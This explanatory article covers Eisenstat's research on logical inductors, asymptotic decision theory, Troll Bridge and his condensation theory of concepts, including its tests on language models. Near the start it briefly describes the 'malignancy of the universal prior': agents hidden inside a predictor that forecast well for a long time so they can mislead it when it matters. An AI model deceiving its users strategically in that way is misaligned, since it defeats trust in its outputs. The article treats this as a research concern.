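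Eisenstat tentatively held that worst-case analysis finds real problems, even when it involves a trader as contrived as this one. Part of his reason was the "malignancy of the universal prior", the concern that a predictor that considers every possible program will give weight to programs containing agents of their own. Those agents might predict well for a long time in order to mislead the predictor when it matters. A rich trader with an agenda is the market equivalent. The analogy makes the worry more plausible, but it doesn't show that such a trader would come to dominate a real system.

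Eisenstat thought this example could be fixed by making the inductor respect propositional logic and give probability 1 to anything already proved. But he saw the example as representing cases where no proof is available and the agent must generalise from experience, and he expected those to need new ideas.

An agent can get experience by exploring, which means occasionally taking each action at random. Garrabrant objected that even a rare bad action could be disastrous, and that an action taken at random may have different effects from the same action taken on purpose. For example, suppose an agent gets $1,000 for choosing action 2, plus $1 million times the probability a predictor assigns to the agent choosing action 1. The predictor can't foresee the agent's random choices, so action 2 earns $1,000 more whenever the agent explores, and the agent learns to choose it every time. The predictor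 learns this too, and the agent loses the million.

Asymptotic decision theory, which MIRI counts among Eisenstat's work and which at least one other researcher helped to invent in late 2016, doesn't condition on actions at all. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* explains a later formulation. The agent has a finite list of strategies and a finite list of "embedders", which are guesses about how the world depends on it. An embedder is a function that takes a strategy and returns a payoff. In each round the agent does three things:

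1. It feeds itself into each embedder and asks the logical inductor for the expected payoff. It discards embedders whose answer differs noticeably from the payoff it expects in reality.
2. For each remaining embedder, it estimates how much it could get by choosing the best strategy according to that embedder.
3. It picks the embedder with the highest estimate and follows that embedder's best strategy.

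If an embedder is too optimistic, the agent earns less than the embedder predicted, and the embedder eventually fails step 1. The agent doesn't have to explore, because the function has a definite output for *always take the 10* even if the agent never takes the 10. In the predictor game, the correct embedder puts the chosen strategy into both the predictor's forecast and the agent's action. It therefore returns a million dollars for "always choose action 1", and an agent that learns to use this embedder gets the million.

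The original paper's guarantee covered only convergent problems. Each listed strategy's action probabilities had to settle to fixed values, as did the payoffs, and a small change in a strategy could change its payoff only slightly. Most games, including "predict this sequence of bits", did not meet these conditions. For those that did, the paper claimed that choosing by expected payoff would do at least as well in the long run as any strategy on the list.

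That theorem is false. Suppose an agent gets 1 for making the same move as an opponent who chooses independently, with the same probabilities. "Always left" and "always right" each get 1. The paper's smoothed choice method treats them as equally good and mixes them half and half, so the players match only half the time and the agent averages 1/2. One of the theory's inventors accepted that the proof contained this error, but thought something like the theorem might still be true. The write-up proposes a replacement as an open conjecture. It also describes a problem with extending the theory to infinitely many embedders. An agent could keep pressing a button that gives it electric shocks, because there would always be some embedder predicting that the next press would start to bring rewards.

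An agent that follows the theory also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, where a reliable predictor flips a coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for, say, 100 dollars. On heads, it gives the agent far more, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the flip, the agent would want to be one that pays. If a digit of pi replaces the coin, a logical inductor may already have worked out the digit by the time the agent decides, and paying then looks like only a loss.

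Eisenstat read the problem as non-convergent if the coin is already known when the agent evaluates its expectations. Even if the agent always pays when asked, its expected payoff doesn't settle down, so the failure falls outside what the theory was supposed to guarantee. That seems right as a defence of the theorem's scope, but it doesn't solve the agent's problem. Garrabrant noted that an agent facing such a problem would want to rewrite itself before learning the answer. A Bayesian could avoid this by choosing a policy from its prior, but nobody knew how to do the same with a logical inductor, whose beliefs don't come from a prior it can go back to.

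### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat's counterexample became better known as a story about a bridge. Demski opens his write-up, *Troll Bridge*, by crediting Eisenstat with all of the results and most of the informal interpretation. He thinks the story itself is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's, but isn't sure. (It has nothing to do with trolling a reasoner by choosing which proofs to show it.)

An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who will blow it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. In the basic version, crossing is worth +10 if PA is consistent and −10 if it isn't, and staying off the bridge is worth 0. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove, and stays off if there is a tie. PA then proves that crossing would be a disaster:

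1. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway.
2. The agent would cross only if it had also proved a better payoff for crossing. PA would then prove two different payoffs for an action that it can verify the agent takes, so PA would be inconsistent.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does lead to −10.
4. So if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10.

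The agent finds this proof and stays off the bridge. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up, but not to its decision, since an agent that acts only on proof can never be sure its logic is consistent.

In another version the agent uses probabilities, and the decision itself looks wrong. This agent gives probability 0 to anything its logic refutes, and it follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if its probability of crossing is 0. Otherwise it maximises expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. If the agent had proved that crossing leads to −10, it would only ever cross because of that rule, so the troll would blow up the bridge, and Löb's theorem applies as before. Even if the payoff from an explosion were −0.000001, the agent would turn down a likely gain of 10, because it is certain that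 crossing would cause an explosion and so doesn't weigh the risk against the gain.

One commenter objected that an uncertain agent needs only a favourable expectation to cross, not a proof. Demski answered that even an uncertain agent will be fully convinced by a proof once it finds one. He says that, in a version where the troll also punishes random crossings, a logical inductor that explores might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, and then one day find the proof and stop. He left out the derivation. A sceptic of the argument for inductors suggested checking what happens when a trader with 90 per cent of the initial wealth strongly favours crossing.

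One reader thought the agent's reasoning looked sane when rephrased: if I cross, I must have proved that it's a good idea, so I must have proved that I'm consistent, so I'm inconsistent, so the bridge blows up. Demski replied with an example from chess. If you see a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves, it would be silly to reject it because only bad players sacrifice their queens, so if you did it you would be a bad player and would bungle the checkmate.

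He conceded that an odd-looking move can be good evidence that your next moves will be bad. He still rejected the circular case, in which the move looks bad *only* because you would have to be a bad player to make it. He could imagine deciding that the proof-based agent was reasonable, but the probabilistic agent seemed "completely wrong" to him, since it had no independent reason to think that crossing was a bad idea. The probabilistic agent is the stronger case against the reasoning, because an agent that can weigh risks should take the odds into account.

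Another commenter suggested that the agent's conclusion is right for an outside observer. An observer who knows the source code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that its logic has failed and expect an explosion. But an agent deciding what to do should consider only the effects of its action. This is the same as Eisenstat's "causally backwards" diagnosis. Demski similarly compares the agent's reasoning to the standard smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory, which treats your actions as evidence about the world, is usually thought to advise against smoking. In Demski's view, proof-based agents make the same kind of inference when they treat crossing as evidence that PA is inconsistent.

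All of his examples rely on some version of the chicken rule, but dropping the rule brings back the spurious proofs of the 5-and-10 problem, which are much more common. Demski thought that avoiding both problems might take a full account of logical counterfactuals, or that Troll Bridge might be too hard to expect any theory to solve. He leaned towards the second view rather than accepting that the agent's reasoning is fine.

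He has since worked on a theory with a different starting point. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider agents that face decisions repeatedly, can't work out every relevant logical fact, and may live in environments that contain descriptions of them. Such an agent must keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about what to do, and follow those that deliver the rewards they predict. As in asymptotic decision theory, the agent tries hypotheses that predict high rewards and stops following them if the rewards don't come.

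## What is condensation, his theory of concepts?

Condensation is Eisenstat's theory of how a reasoner can divide what it knows into concepts. He published it in a 2025 paper, "Condensation: a theory of concepts". Its main result is that two reasoners who organise the same information efficiently enough will end up with roughly the same concepts and be able to translate between them.

### Compression and condensation

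Ordinary information theory, which Claude Shannon founded, is about how short a record of everything can be. Suppose Alice keeps a diary of the birds at her feeder. If most of them are starlings, she can shorten the diary by naming the species only when it is something else. Shannon proved that no code can use fewer bits on average than the *entropy* of what it records, which is the average number of bits needed to write down the value of a random variable. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a coin that nearly always lands heads has much less.

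But Alice might only want to know what visited on one morning. The best compression methods blend all the entries, so she would have to unpack the whole diary. Abram Demski's review of the theory, *Condensation* (2025), describes the alternative as an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list. The clerk has a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. Only the amount of text the clerk fetches counts, not the shelf space or thinking used.

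Visitors can ask several questions at once, so it is more efficient to put shared material in its own notebook. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If the notebook on each subject explained them, the clerk would have to carry the same explanation twice for a visitor who asked about both. A third notebook on differential equations, tagged with both subjects, avoids this.

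### How to score a set of concepts

Eisenstat's paper uses random variables in place of notebooks. The questions become *given variables*, whose values someone may want to know. The notebooks become *latent variables*, which a reasoner posits to organise or explain the givens. The tags become the *contribution relation*, which records the latents needed to reconstruct each given. The latents that contribute to a given must together determine its value exactly.

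The givens don't have to be raw observations. Demski explains that Eisenstat avoided calling them "observable" because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. The latents can contain information that the givens don't determine, so a new concept doesn't have to be definable in terms of old ones.

For any set of questions, the *simple score* is the total entropy of all the latents that contribute to at least one of them. This is slightly too high, because a notebook on fluid mechanics can assume that the reader has the one on differential equations, which the clerk always fetches with it. The *conditioned score* corrects for this by counting only the entropy each latent has left once you know every latent that contributes to all the same givens and at least one more.

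Neither score can be lower than the joint entropy of the questions, which is the average number of bits needed to record all their answers together. Eisenstat calls a condensation *perfect* if its conditioned score equals the joint entropy for every set of questions.

Suppose someone tosses three fair coins, A, B and C. One question is "How did A and B land?" and the other is "How did A and C land?" Here are three ways to organise the answers, with their scores in bits:

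| | First question | Second question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate notebooks for A, B and C | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| One notebook per question | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| One notebook for everything | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| *Joint entropy* | *2* | *2* | *3* |

Only the separate notebooks, with the one for A tagged with both questions, are perfect. Using one notebook per question means writing A twice. With a single notebook, anyone who asks only one question has to read a bit they don't need.

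A commenter on Demski's review objected that "perfect" is a misnomer because one notebook per question is always perfect. The table gives a counterexample, in which one notebook per question uses 4 bits to answer both questions when 3 would be enough. That arrangement is perfect only if the answers are independent, meaning they have no information in common. The objection would be correct if nobody ever asked two questions at once, so the theory depends heavily on the assumption that people do.

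### When perfect condensation is impossible

Some sets of givens have no perfect condensation. One example consists of two fair coin tosses and their "exclusive-or", a third variable that is 1 if the coins land differently and 0 if they match. Each variable has an entropy of 1 bit. Any two have a joint entropy of 2 bits, and because they determine the third, all three also have a joint entropy of 2 bits.

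Suppose there were a perfect condensation. You would need to read 2 bits of latents to recover all three variables, and also 2 bits to recover any two, so the latents that contribute only to the third must contain no information. You would need to read only 1 bit to recover one variable, so the other bit must be in a latent shared by only the other two. This holds for each of the three pairs, so their latents would contain 3 bits. Since all the latents together contain only 2 bits, the latent shared by all three variables would need an entropy of −1 bit, which is impossible.

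Demski says the general reason is that interaction information, a measure of how much several variables have in common, can be negative. He adds that in such cases even an approximately perfect condensation may not exist.

The paper also has an exact test for when perfect condensation is possible, which Gillen and Chiang (2026) set out in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*. There are two conditions, which can be called recovery and independence:

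- **Recovery.** You can work out each latent from any single given it contributes to.
- **Independence.** The latents form a network in which each one depends only on those that contribute more widely. So for any two givens, once you know the latents they share, the rest of the latents for one are independent of the rest for the other.

In the three-coin example, you can work out A from either answer, and B and C are independent. In the exclusive-or example, any two of the variables are independent, so you can't work out the same information from each one.

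Gillen and Chiang also work through a more realistic example, with 36 points scattered on a plane. The points form four clusters of roughly the same shape, arranged in two groups of two. One model generates the points one by one, each depending on all the earlier ones. It scores perfectly for some sets of points and very badly for most. Another turns a single random vector into the whole picture, as many neural networks do, and scores well only for the whole picture. The best model has latents for the centre of each cluster and group, and for the common shape. It comes close to the minimum for most sets of points, but it isn't perfect, because a cluster's position can be estimated only roughly from one of its points.

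### Why good condensations agree

The theorem applies to any two perfect condensations of the same givens, with the same joint probabilities. For any set of givens, each condensation has a collection of latents that contribute to every given in the set. Each of these two collections exactly determines the other.

It has to be about collections because individual latents can differ. In the three-coin example, you could replace the notebook for B with one that records whether A and B match, and the scores would be the same. You can't get B from the new notebook alone, but you can if you also read the notebook for A, which you have to fetch anyway.

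The proof is short when there are two givens. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation, and let W be all of Alice's latents that contribute to both givens.

1. By recovery, you can work out W from the first given alone, or from the second given alone.
2. Bob's latents determine the givens. So you can work out W from his latents for the first given, or from his latents for the second.
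3. By independence, once you know the latents Bob uses for both, the rest of these two groups are independent of each other.
4. If you can work something out from either of two independent sources, it can't vary with either of them. So the latents Bob uses for both givens already determine W.

Swapping Alice and Bob gives the other direction, and you can handle larger sets by adding one given at a time.

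The argument also works with small errors. Suppose each conditioned score in both condensations exceeds the joint entropy by at most 0.01 bits. Recovering W from each of the two givens then loses at most 0.01 bits, and the failure of independence adds at most 0.01 more. So Bob's shared latents leave at most 0.03 bits of W undetermined. Each extra given in the set adds at most 0.02 bits.

Theorem 6.8, which Eisenstat calls the objectivity theorem, is his general version for imperfect condensations. As Gillen and Chiang explain, it lets you compare a concept in one system with a slightly larger group of latents in the other, to include information that has leaked into neighbouring concepts. It then bounds the mismatch by how badly independence fails. Demski's review describes a "comparison theorem" without giving its number, but the description fits Theorem 6.8.

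The theorem doesn't guarantee that good condensations exist, and the condition that a latent can be recovered from a single given is very restrictive. For example, the unknown bias of a coin is the obvious concept behind a series of tosses, but you can learn little about it from one toss. In a 2026 survey of research directions, Eisenstat therefore proposes *almost perfect condensation*, which only requires that a latent can be recovered from a large enough number of the givens it contributes to. He also limits the number of latents and requires approximate independence.

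His example uses loaded dice with unknown biases. Each given might be the sum of rolls of two different dice, and you can work out every bias from enough of these sums. Two almost perfect condensations should have latents that match one to one, as long as different latents contribute to sufficiently different sets of givens. Even without that condition, a small set of latents in one determines each latent in the other.

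Eisenstat concedes that the dice example is artificial and that his definition includes many somewhat arbitrary choices. The definition's relation to the scores is also only partly worked out. Low conditioned scores imply its recovery and independence conditions, but those conditions imply low scores only with a stronger form of recovery.

The proviso is also a problem for ordinary scenes. A picture of a tree might have one latent for the overall shape and others for the branches. To keep a branch separate from the tree, you would need to be able to work out the tree's shape without looking near that branch. But you would not expect to know the tree's shape very well until you had looked there.

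### Natural latents, and how objective concepts are

John Wentworth's theory of natural latents has a similar aim. *Natural Latents* (2025) considers two agents whose models make the same predictions about what they observe but may use different latent variables. It looks for properties that would guarantee that the agents' concepts can be translated faithfully into each other.

A *natural latent* is a variable that you can recover from any one of the observed variables, and once you know it, the observed variables are independent of one another. In the three-coin example, A is a natural latent for the two answers. B and C are not, because each affects only one answer. Condensation also treats variables like B and C as latents.

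Gillen and Chiang showed how to convert between condensations and natural latents. If you have a good condensation and choose some of the givens, all the latents that contribute to more than one of them together form a weak natural latent, meaning that you can recover it from all the chosen givens but one. In the other direction, a natural latent together with the original variables forms a condensation with at most twice the error.

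They also showed that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of the one for perfect condensations. Condensation covers many overlapping concepts, while a natural latent is a single undivided variable. This generality weakens the guarantee, because a latent in one condensation may depend on the more widely shared latents above its counterpart in the other, as well as on the counterpart itself.

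According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests there is one universally correct way to represent things. Eisenstat prefers an "intersubjective" account, in which agents can share concepts without any such standard. Demski comments that the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this preference, since it gives conditions under which there is a correct set of latents, up to translation.

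Demski is right if the givens are fixed, but the agents must share those givens. In *Condensation and relevance*, he explains that they must agree that the given variables exist, though not on every question about them. Gillen and Chiang likewise say that "inter-subjective" would be more accurate than "objective", because the result relies on similar observations and other shared assumptions. The theorem allows two agents interested in different questions to divide up the world differently. It offers a correct set of concepts relative to a list of questions, which is less than the universal standard Eisenstat objects to but more than his preference would suggest.

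One of his later examples fits the preference better. In it, a walker steps left or right at random. You could describe the path by recording the walker's position halfway through, then halfway through each half, and so on. Someone else could cut the path at different points and get an equally good description. A few latents in one description nearly determine each latent in the other, though the two sets don't match one for one. Eisenstat doesn't know whether a better result is possible.

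### What the theory leaves out

Condensation ignores the amount of computation required, so a notebook that took the clerk a century to decode would score as well as one in plain English. Demski also finds the retrieval rule artificial, because the results hold only if visitors ask several questions at once and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag.

If you instead treated several questions as one longer question, and let a master notebook tell the clerk what to fetch, the best solution would be to compress each answer separately and fetch only that. There would then be no reason to have shared concepts. Demski suggests there might be a reason again if you counted storage as well as retrieval. Minimizing storage alone would mean compressing everything together, so a theory of concepts might lie somewhere between that and storing every answer separately.

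The algorithmic version of condensation, which uses strings of text or programs in place of random variables, has a further problem. Gillen's notes, *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting*, give an example where it should work well, an image of two red squares on a black background. Ideally, one string describes red squares in general, two more describe the individual squares, and a top string connects them. This is inefficient if you ask about a single pixel, but nearly optimal if you ask about all the pixels in a square.

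Now suppose the data are tosses of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Recording one toss takes at least one whole bit, however predictable the toss is, so recording the bias saves nothing. You could save space by encoding several tosses together, but then you would have to read more bits to look up just one.

According to Gillen, Eisenstat's possible solution is to have the top string assign probabilities to the other strings, and to score each one by how improbable it is. Heads would then count as about half a bit and tails as about 1.7 bits. Demski proposes much the same in *Condensation and relevance*, with symbols that count for different amounts, but he wasn't sure how to work it out fully.

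### Has anyone tested it on neural networks?

Demski suggests two ways condensation could help people understand what a neural network is computing. They could treat the network's internal activity as the givens and look for latents that condense it well, or design new networks that resemble a condensation. When a sceptical reader asked why this offered any hope, Demski answered that the theory gives some evidence that different minds would structure the same problem similarly, because they provably do under certain conditions.

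Kirchner (2026) tried a related experiment in *Elementary Condensation*. Eisenstat's paper gives no method for finding a good condensation, so Kirchner took candidate concepts from language models and used the score to compare them. The givens were the words, or tokens, at each position in a short text. The candidates came from three methods of breaking down a model's internal activity:

- A sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are rarely active.
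- Principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for the directions in which the activity varies most.
- Random directions, as a control.

Kirchner turned each feature into a yes-or-no variable and tagged it with the positions it correlated with. The score measured how many bits the features saved compared with storing every token separately.

On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86 per cent of the way to the score of the true concepts. It scored best when each feature was on 15 per cent of the time, the true rate. On 50,000 openings of children's stories, it beat PCA, and PCA beat random directions, both with a small model and with GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Its top feature detected "once upon a time there was a", which gives information about every position at once.

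PCA did clearly better on a task where GPT-2 had to recognise a repeated word. The shared concept was which of 50 words had come first. Given four features, the sparse autoencoder used each one to detect a single word, which covered about 2 per cent of cases, while PCA divided the words into broad groups. Four broad divisions give more information about which of the 50 words came first than four single-word detectors do. When Kirchner reduced the pool to 8 words, PCA's lead shrank.

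So the score seems to measure something useful, at least on small problems. But on random windows of web text, none of the methods did noticeably better than storing the tokens separately. Kirchner says this doesn't show that ordinary text lacks shared concepts, since the text's structure may not line up with token positions. Changing the procedure didn't change how the methods ranked, but the exact numbers depended on how Kirchner weighted the different questions.

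The experiment didn't test Eisenstat's theorem. Kirchner suggested testing it by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they find the same concepts with the same tags.
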